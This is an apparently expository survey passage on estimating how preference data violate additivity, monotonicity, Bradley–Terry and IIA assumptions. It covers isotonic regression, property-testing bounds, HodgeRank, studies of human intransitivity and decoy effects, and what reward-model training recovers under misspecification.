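The interaction formula is only correct if the attributes are independent in the population of options. Real attributes rarely are, since large hotels tend to have both a pool and a gym and small ones neither. Suppose 45% of hotels have both, 45% have neither and 5% have each one alone, and a guest values each hotel at x₁ + x₂, so a pool and a gym each add 1. Hotels with a pool are worth 1.9 on average and the overall average is 1, so the pool appears to have a main effect of +0.9. If the attributes were independent, the effect would be +0.5. The rest comes from the gyms that usually accompany pools. The average plus the two main effects predicts a value of 2.8 for a hotel with both amenities. Its true value is 2, so the procedure reports an interaction of −0.8 even though the guest's values contain none.

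The Fourier products χ_S are now correlated, so their squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance. The distance is still well defined, and the analyst can compute it by finding the nearest additive function with weighted least squares and measuring the remaining gap. But there is no longer a unique way to divide the variance between attributes. The four-point test still works because it uses no averages, although it may require the value of a very rare kind of hotel, such as a ten-room guesthouse with a pool and no other facilities.

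### Isotonic regression

Monotonicity is a set of inequalities, one for every way of improving a single attribute. Isotonic regression finds the nearest function that satisfies them. With a single attribute and the root-mean-square norm, the usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. *L infinity Isotonic Regression for Linear, Multidimensional, and Tree Orders* (2015) describes this algorithm as merging neighbouring groups of options whenever their fitted values are in the wrong order.

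For example, a coffee drinker might value zero, one, two and three spoonfuls of sugar at 3, 6, 5 and 1, while the learner assumes that more sugar is never worse. The algorithm works from left to right. It accepts the rise from 3 to 6, but the drop from 6 to 5 violates the assumption, so it replaces both values with their average, 5.5. The next value, 1, is below 5.5, so the algorithm averages 6, 5 and 1 together, which gives 4. This is still above the first value, 3, so the algorithm stops at 3, 4, 4, 4. The distance between these values and the original ones is 1.87.

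With several attributes, one option can be better in one respect and worse in another, so the options may have no single order in which neighbours can be merged. *Accelerating the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm for isotonic distributional regression* (2020) gives a formula for this case. A set of options is upper if it includes every option at least as good, on all attributes, as some member of the set, and lower if it includes every option at most as good. For each lower set that contains a given option, the formula takes the highest average value over its overlaps with the upper sets that contain the option. The fitted value is the smallest of these highest averages. In the earlier pie example at γ = −1.5, the only lower set that contains the pie with both toppings is the set of all four pies. The upper sets that contain this pie have averages of 0.5 for the pie alone, 0.75 with one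 single-topping pie added, 0.833 with both added and 0.625 with all four pies, so its fitted value is 0.833.

In the largest-gap norm, the distance is half the largest drop, where a drop is the amount by which an option's value falls short of the value of an option it should match or beat. The coffee drinker's value drops by 5 between one spoonful and three. A monotone function has no such drop, so at least one of the two values must move by 2.5 or more. No value has to move further than 2.5, because the analyst can get a monotone function by replacing each value with the midpoint between the highest value at that amount of sugar or less and the lowest value at that amount or more.

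To compute the distance as the share of options changed, computer scientists draw a graph in which each option is a point and a line joins every pair in the wrong order. One, two and three spoonfuls are all joined to one another, and zero is joined to three. Changing the values of a set of options can restore monotonicity exactly when every line has at least one end in that set. Such a set is called a vertex cover. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives the distance as the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by the number of options. Here the smallest cover has two of the four options, for example one and three spoonfuls, so the distance is 1/2.

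A matching, which is a set of lines that share no endpoints, gives a quicker estimate. Each line in a matching requires a separate change, and if no other line can be added, the smallest cover has at most twice as many options as the matching has lines. The line between one and three spoonfuls is such a matching by itself, so the smallest number of options that must change is one or two.

Matchings also give the average absolute gap exactly. Lange and Vasilyan weight each line by the size of the drop and prove that the distance is the total weight of the heaviest matching divided by the number of options. For the coffee drinker, the heaviest matching is the single drop of 5, so the distance is 5/4.

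| Distance to the monotone functions | Coffee drinker | A nearest monotone function |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 2.5 | 2, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 1.87 | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Average absolute gap | 1.25 | 3, 5, 5, 5 |
| Share of options changed | 1/2 | 3, 6, 6, 6 |

### Estimating the distance to monotonicity from a sample

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how few queries are enough when nobody can examine every option. Most of its results on monotonicity are for Boolean functions, which have only two values, such as 1 for an acceptable hotel and 0 for an unacceptable one. The distance, written ε below, is usually the share of options whose values must change to make the function monotone.

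A simple method is to pick an option at random, improve one of its attributes and see whether the value falls. Let ν be the share of such steps that lower the value. Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019), in *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, cite the bounds

ε/n ≤ ν ≤ 2ε.

These bounds are far apart because the ratio of ν to the distance varies widely. If a guest accepts exactly the hotels without a pool, half of all values must change, so the distance is 1/2. Only the steps that add a pool are violations, so ν is 1/n, which is a tenth of the distance when there are 20 attributes. If a guest accepts every hotel except the one with every amenity, ν is twice the distance.

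Pallavoor and colleagues narrow the range by estimating how many of the bad steps form a matching. They use random sets of attributes to define the matchings, so that an algorithm can check whether a step belongs to one by querying only its two ends and their neighbours. If the true distance is at least α, a number of queries polynomial in n and 1/α gives an estimate between the true distance and about √n times that distance, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 2/3. For 100 attributes the factor is around 10 or more, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with a true distance of 0.05. No Boolean function is further than 0.5 from monotone, because one of the two constant functions agrees with it on at least half the options.

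Pallavoor and colleagues prove that an algorithm that chooses all its queries in advance needs more than 2^(n^κ) queries to improve the factor to n^(1/2 − κ), for any constant κ between 0 and 1/2. They leave open whether choosing each query based on earlier answers would help.

Their algorithm is for Boolean functions, but Black, Kalemaj and Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing*, show that it also works for real-valued ones, with a factor of about √(n log n). They split the options into separate regions, turn v into a Boolean function on each region by checking whether it exceeds a threshold that can vary from option to option, and prove that the resulting Boolean distances add up to at least half of the original distance. Using the same threshold for every option can lose almost all of the violation, because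 for some functions with r distinct values, every such threshold gives a Boolean function whose distance is at most ε/r.

Thresholds do work for the average absolute gap, because it equals the Boolean distance added up over all thresholds. The coffee drinker's values exceed any threshold between 1 and 3 for every amount of sugar except three spoonfuls, so one option in four must change. The same share must change for thresholds between 3 and 6. The two ranges have a total width of 5, and multiplying that by 1/4 gives 1.25, as before.

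Estimating ε to within a small additive error, rather than to within a factor, takes much more computation. Lange and Vasilyan do it for Boolean functions in time 2^Õ(√n/ε′), where ε′ is the permitted error and Õ hides logarithmic factors. They need only the values of randomly drawn options. Their algorithm first finds a polynomial of limited degree that is close both to the data and to some monotone function. It then turns the polynomial into an exactly monotone function and rounds its values to yes or no. This also makes it a learning algorithm, because the monotone function it returns disagrees with the true function on at most ε + O(ε′) of the options. Theorists call this agnostic learning because it does not assume that the true function is monotone. An earlier algorithm from *Properly learning monotone functions via local reconstruction* (2022) took similar time but guaranteed only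 an error of at most 3ε + ε′.

This method uses fewer queries than querying everything only when the number of attributes is enormous. The degree of the polynomial in the proof is about (4√n/ε′) log(4/ε′). For an error of 0.1, this exceeds n unless there are more than 20,000 attributes, and with fewer attributes the limit on the degree excludes nothing. The bound may be loose, but Chen, De and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*, show that some exponential growth in the number of queries is unavoidable if the queries are fixed in advance. Even estimating the distance to within a constant additive error then takes at least 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) queries in the worst case. They prove this for Boolean functions, which are a special case of real-valued functions, so the general problem is at least as hard.

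Deciding whether a function is exactly monotone or at least ε away takes far fewer queries. For Boolean functions it takes about √n/ε², and *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) proves that even adaptive algorithms cannot do much better. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) notes one weakness of this bound, that it applies at ever smaller distances as the exponent approaches 1/2. Chen and colleagues call such tests brittle because they may reject a function with even one violation. They are therefore a poor guide to human values, which are unlikely to be perfectly monotone.

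In practice, the options may also not form a complete grid of yes/no attributes. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) studies real-valued functions on any finite set of N options, some of which are better than others, such as the flats currently for rent. A long-known test needs on the order of √(N/ε) queries, which is about 316 for 10,000 flats and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Yoshida finds tests that need fewer queries for sets with few direct comparisons between options, and proves that the √N growth is nearly unavoidable in the worst case.

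For attributes with many levels, *Testing k-Monotonicity* (Canonne, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to estimate the distance of a Boolean function with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of levels. That number grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and for two attributes and an accuracy of 0.1 it is about a million before constants and logarithms. Continuous attributes, such as floor space, are easier to handle if the values change gradually. *Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L¹ Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions* (Ferreira Pinto, 2023) bounds the average absolute gap by a constant times the average total of the downward slopes. This leads to a test with on the order of nL/ε queries, where L limits the steepness of the function and ε is now the average absolute gap. The bound works in one direction only, because a function with many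 tiny ripples can have steep downward slopes everywhere and still be very close to monotone.

### Repairing a nearly monotone function

A developer may want to replace v with a monotone function without computing that function for every option. Lange and Vasilyan give an algorithm that computes the repaired value of a single option by querying v at related options. The repaired values for different options all belong to the same monotone function. Unlike their distance estimate, this result holds for real-valued functions on any finite partial order. If v has values between −1 and 1 and its average absolute distance from the nearest monotone function is α, the repaired function differs from v by at most 2α + 3ε′ on average, where ε′ is the precision of the rounding.

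The algorithm rounds the values, writes them in binary and repairs one digit at a time, starting with the most significant. Each repair swaps the values of options that are in the wrong order. The monotone function nearest to v is α from v, and a swap never increases the average distance to any monotone function, so the repaired function is also at most α from that monotone function. Each answer takes (Δ log N)^O(log h · log(1/ε′)) queries, where Δ is the largest number of options better or worse than any one option and h is the length of the longest chain of improvements. This number is small if most options are incomparable, but for n yes/no attributes it still grows roughly as 2^√n.

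For the coffee drinker, swapping values until they are in the right order gives 1, 3, 5, 6. The average change is 2.5, twice the distance of 1.25. The repaired function ranks three spoonfuls highest, although the drinker likes that coffee least. Repair therefore makes sense if the violations are errors in an otherwise monotone function, but it also removes violations that are part of what the person wants.

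### Noisy answers

The algorithms above mostly assume that a query returns the exact value, but a person may rate the same item differently each time. When we measure departures from additivity, this random error adds to the apparent interaction. If the hotel guest's ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared gap from the additive projection is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125, and four fifths of it is noise. Asking about each hotel twice lets the analyst correct for this, because half the average squared difference between the two answers estimates the noise variance. But a guest who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and the analyst will then mistake noise for interaction.

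Noise affects the share of options changed more than the average absolute gap. Suppose a guest is indifferent between all hotels and rates each one with a tiny random error. If each hotel with a pool is paired with the otherwise identical hotel without one, about half of the pairs will be in the wrong order. At least about a quarter of the ratings must then change, however small the errors are, while the average absolute gap stays tiny. Canonne and colleagues consider distances like the average gap more natural for real-valued functions, and they are also preferable for noisy ratings. The largest gap tends to grow with the number of ratings, because more ratings bring more extreme errors.

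Theorists introduced tolerant testing, which accepts functions that are close to monotone, partly to deal with noisy data. In its standard model, however, errors are a fixed part of the function, so repeating a query returns the same wrong answer. Lange and Vasilyan extend their learning algorithm to yes/no answers that vary at random, and it still predicts them almost as well as the best monotone function can. Its prediction error then includes both noise and violations of monotonicity. Suppose a guest accepts good hotels 88% of the time and bad ones 12% of the time. These probabilities are monotone, but every monotone yes/no function will mispredict at least 12% of the answers. A guest whose answers never change, but who makes exceptions for 12% of hotels, could produce the same error rate. Lange and Vasilyan's proof relies on a random sample from a very large set of options almost never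 containing the same option twice. Without repeated questions, no algorithm can tell these two guests apart.

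## How is the violation estimated from choices?

Most preference data consist of choices rather than stated values for every option, so the analyst sees only how often a person or group picks a over b. The violation distance is then the distance from the true choice probabilities to the nearest probabilities the model allows, and the analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of choices.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal u(a) − u(b), so we can estimate differences in value from choice frequencies. The diner who finds two toppings too rich (γ = −1.5) picks custard pie over plain pie 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The same diner picks pie with both toppings over pie with ice cream alone only 38% of the time, a log-odds of −0.5. Custard therefore raises the value of plain pie by 1 but lowers the value of pie with ice cream by 0.5. The difference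 between these effects, −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, is the Δ of the four-point test. With 100 answers to each question, its standard error is about 0.3, so the interaction would be easy to detect.

This calculation relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If the formula is wrong, log-odds are not differences in value, and a person with additive values may seem to have interactions. The analyst should therefore test the choice model first.

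### The cycle condition

Write ℓ(a, b) for the log-odds of choosing a over b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle add up to zero, because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c) + ℓ(c, a) = [u(a) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(c)] + [u(c) − u(a)] = 0.

Conversely, if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero, the analyst can construct u by giving one option the value 0 and adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons to each of the others. Two chains to the same option form a cycle, so they give the same value. When the data include every pair, the analyst only needs to check triangles, since any longer cycle splits into triangles. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to currency markets. Exchange rates are consistent with a single price for each currency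 exactly when nobody can make money by trading around a loop.

Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.6. Each log-odds is ln 1.5 = 0.405, so the total around the cycle is 1.216. In any Bradley–Terry model this total is 0, so the three gaps between the data and the model must add up to 1.216. The sum of their squares is smallest when each gap is 0.405. The nearest Bradley–Terry model therefore scores the three options equally and predicts a probability of 0.5 for each pair, which differs from the data by 0.1.

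Choices can violate the condition even when their ranking is transitive, as in the earlier example where the odds of a over b, b over c and a over c were three, two and four to one. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 0.405, and the nearest model spreads that total evenly over the three pairs. The fitted odds are 2.6, 1.7 and 4.6 to one, so each fitted probability is within about three percentage points of the true one.

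### Separating the consistent part from the cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of options with a method known as HodgeRank. It looks for scores s that minimise

Σ w(a, b) · [s(a) − s(b) − ℓ(a, b)]²,

where the sum runs over all compared pairs and w(a, b) is the number of times people compared a with b. The fitted differences are the consistent part of the data, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted squares add up to the weighted squares of the original log-odds, and the cyclic share is a squared violation distance on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1.5% for the person with odds of three, two and four to one, and 100% for the cycle with probabilities of 0.6. The calculation is an ordinary least-squares regression. By contrast, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is computationally intractable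 for large sets.

If some pairs are missing, the cyclic part consists of the curl, which shows up in triangles, and the harmonic component, which appears only in longer cycles. Suppose people compare a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a, and each option beats the next with probability 0.6. These data contain no triangles, so checking triangles cannot reveal the violation, yet the log-odds around the loop add up to 1.62.

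Jiang and colleagues suggest, loosely, that a large curl with a small harmonic component means the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but unreliable between items ranked close together. For example, gourmets' preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) removes the harmonic component by modelling a preference for every pair, which means the model has to infer preferences for pairs that nobody compared.

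The estimated violation also depends on the scale used to measure preference. Jiang and colleagues list other ways to measure how strongly people prefer a to b, including the probability of choosing a minus the probability of choosing b. On that scale, odds of three, two and six to one become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.71. The first two sum to 0.83 rather than 0.71, so a cyclic part appears even though the odds satisfy the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Only a cyclic part in log-odds is evidence against that model. But log-odds are infinite when one option wins every comparison, so with small samples the analyst often has to smooth them or use another scale.

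A more serious difficulty is that sampling error also produces apparent cycles. With ten equally good options and ten comparisons of each pair, the true cyclic part is zero, but the estimated one has a root-mean-square size of about 0.57 in log-odds, more than the 0.405 of the genuine cycle above.

### Tests for pairwise comparisons

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, designed a test that corrects for sampling error. Their measure of the violation is essentially the root-mean-square gap between the true choice probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model (also called Bradley–Terry–Luce).

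To avoid searching for that model directly, they imagine a walker who stands at one option and moves to others in proportion to how often those options beat it. Let π(a) be the share of time the walker spends at a in the long run. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, π(a) is proportional to e^u(a), and every pair satisfies

[π(a) + π(b)] · P(a over b) = π(a).

The test adds up the squared differences between the two sides. Makur and Singh prove that the square root of this total, suitably scaled, equals the distance to within constant factors. The total involves squared probabilities. Squaring an observed frequency overestimates these on average, so if a wins z of k comparisons, they instead use z(z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), whose average is exactly the squared probability.

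With n options and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest distance the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). When the data cover all pairs, no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that answers are independent, that no option is almost certain to beat another, and that the comparisons connect all the options well.

Makur and Singh ran a simulation in which each option had a single opponent against which its chance of winning was off by η, and all other pairs were even. With 12 comparisons per pair, the smallest η that the test could detect was about the same for 32 options as for 128. The average violation over all pairs shrinks as options are added, but the test becomes more sensitive at the same rate. With n options and k comparisons per pair, testing every pair takes on the order of n²k answers. If the analyst chooses pairs at random,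 on the order of kn log n answers are enough.

The theory does not supply the constants, so Makur and Singh set the rejection threshold from data. They either simulate many Bradley–Terry data sets and take the 95th percentile of the test statistic, or find cycles in the recorded answers and reverse them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle of three answers is exactly as likely as its reverse, so reversing cycles makes no difference on average. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, which violates the model, one direction has a probability of 0.216 and the other 0.064.

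Makur and Singh applied the test to cricket and American football. For one-day cricket internationals between eight teams from 1999 to 2017, the statistic exceeded the threshold in most of the periods they examined. They attribute part of this result to home advantage, which a single score per team cannot represent. For fifteen American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted well over short periods but failed over long ones, presumably because the teams' abilities changed. Preference data can have similar problems, because annotators may favour whichever response they read first and may change their standards over a long project. The test statistic can help identify the first problem because it separates into a part for order effects and a part for cycles.

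A Bradley–Terry test may also reject data only because the noise has a different shape. Thurstone models keep a value for each option but replace the logistic function with another, often the normal distribution. The difference is usually slight. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c two thirds of the time, the logistic model predicts that a beats c 85.7% of the time, and the normal model predicts 86.5%. Distinguishing the two models would take about 7,000 comparisons of a with c, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly.

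*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) gives a test for any chosen function in this family. The test fits the values to half of the answers and uses the other half to measure the gap between the fitted and actual choice probabilities. The smallest detectable distance is again proportional to 1/√(nk) when the data include every pair. For sparser designs, such as a single large cycle of comparisons, the upper and lower bounds on this distance differ by a factor of √n, so its exact scaling is unknown.

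Makur and Singh tried this test on votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where users compare answers from two language models. They started with the five models that appeared most often, added two at a time, and repeated the test on many random splits of the data. With few models, about 10% of the splits exceeded the 95% threshold for either the logistic or the normal version. With 21 models, about 60% did. They conclude that a single scale works well for groups of about nine models.

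This is decent evidence of misfit in the larger group, but it does not show how large the misfit is. A rejection rate depends on both the size of the violation and the sensitivity of the test, which changes with the number of models and votes. The votes also come from many users with different prompts, and the analysis kept track of which answer came first, so order effects count as misfit.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives in larger menus

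Pairwise comparisons can't test most of what IIA implies. In the earlier example with "dog", "cat" and "feline", every pair splits evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model with three equal values fits the pairwise data perfectly. The violation appears only when people choose from all three, and the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

Testing IIA in general means testing it on every possible menu, which takes a very large number of answers. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that the number of answers a reliable test needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus tested.

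| Options | √d for all pairs | √d for all menus of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 71 |
| 20 | 19 | 3,238 |
| 40 | 39 | 4.7 million |

These figures omit a constant factor, but the number of choices required grows roughly linearly with the number of options when the menus are pairs, and exponentially when all menus are included. A test needs this many because choices can violate IIA in vastly more ways than they can satisfy it. For example, a person's choices might satisfy IIA on every menu except one with seventeen options. To prove the bound, Seshadri and Ugander construct many violations that leave the totals used to fit the model unchanged, so a test has to recognise each one separately.

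Pairwise tests do not need exponentially many observations because they consider far fewer possible violations, but they cannot replace tests of IIA on larger menus. Someone who only needs predictions for pairs and triples can still test IIA on those menus alone, and Seshadri and Ugander consider such restricted tests the most practical approach. Their result is also for the worst case, so a researcher who suspects a particular violation, such as the effect of near-duplicates, can look for it with a small experiment.

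The standard tests of IIA in economics estimate the model with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates differ. These tests have a poor record even on small problems. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which the tests often rejected IIA when the data came from an IIA model, even in very large samples, and often accepted it when the data did not.

### Noise, changing preferences and pooled annotators

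Choices can form a cycle by chance even when the person's values are not cyclic. Suppose a person is indifferent between three options and compares each pair once, choosing at random. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. If the options are spaced one unit apart under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle still appears 13% of the time. Repeating the comparisons helps to identify chance cycles, because they go in both directions equally often.

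A cycle in repeated choices may still come from a person whose ranking is transitive at every moment but varies from day to day. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the probabilities of the three choices can add up to at most 2, however the rankings vary. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6 they add up to 1.8, so changing preferences could explain it entirely. For example, the person might have each of the rankings abc, bca and cab on 4 days in 15, and each of the three reversed rankings on 1 day in 15. A cycle in which every probability exceeds two thirds would rule out this explanation.

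The same limit applies to a group of people who each have a fixed ranking but disagree with one another. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three annotators are enough to produce a majority cycle. The paper also proves, under one further assumption, that a reward model can reproduce the majority's choice for every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles. The Bradley–Terry model has a much stronger requirement, because it must also match the size of each majority.

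To study one person's values, an analyst therefore needs many answers from that person, collected over a short period with the options in random order. Most large preference data sets contain few repeated questions, so they can show that a single value function does not fit, but not why. One person can still have genuinely cyclic preferences. Jiang and colleagues note that someone who judges options by several criteria can run into the same paradox as a group of voters.

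### How large are violations in human choices?

The best-known evidence for intransitive choice comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered students pairs from a list of five gambles. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5, and each further gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Some students preferred the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours on the list and the better chance when they were far apart, which produces a cycle. But Tversky had selected his eight participants from 18 because they showed signs of intransitivity in a trial session, so we cannot use the experiment to estimate how common such people are.

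Later work has weakened the result further. *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (Iverson and Falmagne, 1985) reanalysed the answers with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and found that many of them were consistent with transitive rankings that vary over time. Strong evidence of stable cycles in individuals is therefore scarce. This doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive, because a model with varying rankings can fit many patterns of choice.

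Violations of expected utility theory can be measured by giving people two problems in which the theory requires the same choice and estimating how many switch. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain amount. When both probabilities were divided by four, to 25% and 20%, only 35% preferred the smaller prize, so at least 45% of the participants switched. Under expected utility theory, nobody should switch, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both expected utilities by four. The choices were hypothetical.

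Noise could account for some of this common-ratio effect. Dividing the difference in expected utility by four makes the choice harder, so answers should move towards an even split. If everyone had the same utilities and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the share choosing the smaller prize would fall from 80% to 59% without any violation. The further fall to 35% needs another explanation, such as differences between people or a preference for certainty. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to separate noise from preference in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked 900 people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the kind the original result suggests. When the same people made choices, noise could generate the effect.

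Decoy effects are violations of IIA in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Simonson and Tversky describe an example in *Choice in Context* (1992). When they offered 106 people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When they offered 115 others a less attractive pen as well, 46% took the elegant pen, 52% the money and 2% the other pen. The odds of choosing the elegant pen over the money rose by a factor of about 1.6, or 0.45 in log-odds. Varying or pooled rankings cannot explain the rise in the elegant pen's share, because adding an option never moves a different option to the top of anyone's ranking. Sampling error can, because the ten-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors in groups of this size.

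Attempts to reproduce decoy effects have given mixed results. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts and found a reliable effect in 11. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found that the effect mostly appears when the experimenter describes each option by numbers, and tends to disappear when people see pictures or try the products. Huber, Payne and Puto, who first reported the effect, replied that it requires people to notice that the decoy is inferior and to have no strong preference beforehand. These conditions may nearly hold when a preference learner presents options as short lists of attributes, but probably don't when it collects judgements of long texts.

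Monotonicity can also fail, and the failure depends on how the researcher asks. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger, so the extra pieces lowered the stated value by 29%. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one ($32.03 against $29.70). A learner trained on separate ratings would therefore find a large violation of monotonicity, while one trained on direct comparisons might find none. The general pattern appears to be robust, since *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) replicated another of Hsee's experiments, in which an expensive scarf seemed a more generous gift than a coat that was cheap for a coat but cost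 more than the scarf.

### Cycles in language-model data

Researchers now report frequent cycles in data about language models, but most of these findings are not about human values. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews studies of language models that act as judges and concludes that their pairwise judgements are often intransitive, especially when the judge is weak. It also cites a finding that cycles are more common when the items are close in quality. Random errors would produce the same pattern, because they reverse close comparisons more often than easy ones.

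The paper summarises the amount of cycling with a coefficient that is near 1 when there are almost no circular triples and near 0 when there are as many as possible. When the coefficient is low, it is hard to tell a judge with systematic cycles from one that answers at random. With 21 items, a judge who flips a coin for every pair would produce about 333 circular triples on average, and the maximum is 385.

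*Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions. Here the "voters" are performance measures, such as accuracy and running time, and one model beats another if it is better on at least two of three measures. The result shows how easily combining several criteria by majority vote can produce cycles. But a subject counts as cyclic if even one triple of models forms a cycle under any triple of measures, which is an easy criterion to meet. Three independent random rankings of three models produce a majority cycle about 6% of the time, and 20 models contain 1,140 triples.

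A reward model can also include cycles explicitly. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the log-odds of preferring one response to another as a difference in scores plus a cyclic term, much as HodgeRank does. The cyclic term is computed from a vector for each response and changes sign when the two responses are swapped. On the RewardBench 2 test, one version of their model improved on the standard one by 1.23%, with notable gains on questions where several answers are equally good. That gain may reflect better handling of ties as much as cycles in people's preferences. To test cycles directly, Huang and colleagues constructed them from a set of rated responses by switching between the qualities being rated. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles when they are present, but it does not estimate how common cycles are in human annotators' judgements.

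## What does a learner recover when its assumptions are false?

When a learner's assumptions are false, maximum likelihood still converges, as the data grow, to the model in the assumed class that is closest to the person's true choice probabilities. The likelihood determines how that distance is measured, so the analyst cannot choose which errors count most.

To derive this distance, suppose question i makes up a share wᵢ of all questions, the person picks the first option with probability pᵢ, and the model predicts mᵢ. As answers accumulate, the average loss per answer approaches

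Σ wᵢ · [−pᵢ ln mᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − mᵢ)].

The lowest conceivable value has mᵢ = pᵢ for every question. It is the same for every model, so subtracting it doesn't change which model is best. What remains is

Σ wᵢ · [pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the predicted probability. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. An error near certainty gives a much larger divergence than an error of the same size near 50%. Predicting 60% when the truth is 50% gives a divergence of 0.020, but predicting 1% when the truth is 11% gives 0.169.

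If the assumptions are true, a single model brings every bracket to zero, so the weights wᵢ don't affect which model is learned, provided the questions are varied enough to identify it. If the assumptions are false, fitting some questions better means fitting others worse, and the best compromise depends on how often the analyst asks each question.

### The same diner, different questions

Take again the diner with the values v = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂, for whom custard (x₂) adds 1 to a pie without ice cream (x₁) and subtracts 0.5 from a pie with it. Suppose the toppings occur independently and a share q of the pies have ice cream. The least-squares weight on custard is then the average of the two effects:

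(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5q.

This weight is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative above it. Two analysts studying the same diner could therefore reach opposite conclusions about custard if one observed the diner in a café that seldom serves ice cream and the other in a café that nearly always does. If the toppings did not interact in the diner's preferences, both analysts would find a weight of 1.

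Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices gives almost the same result. Suppose each question offers two pies that differ only in whether they have custard, and both pies have ice cream in a share q of the questions. The true probability of choosing custard is 38% with ice cream and 73% without it. An additive model has to predict the same probability in both cases, and the likelihood is highest when that prediction equals the overall frequency of choosing custard.

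| Questions about pies with ice cream | Least-squares weight on custard | Bradley–Terry weight on custard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 90% | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The Bradley–Terry weight changes sign at about 65%. If the analyst instead draws both pies in each question at random, the weight changes sign when about 66% of pies have ice cream.

This dependence also gives the analyst a simple check. If the same model is fitted separately to two parts of the questions and the weights differ by more than sampling error can explain, the model is wrong. The check only works if the two parts differ in the right respect. With a random split, both halves would have the same q and the check would detect nothing.

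### Bradley–Terry scores in preference data

Language-model developers usually store preferences as triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the distribution of these triplets without assuming that underlying scores generated it. They prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the KL divergence derived above, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

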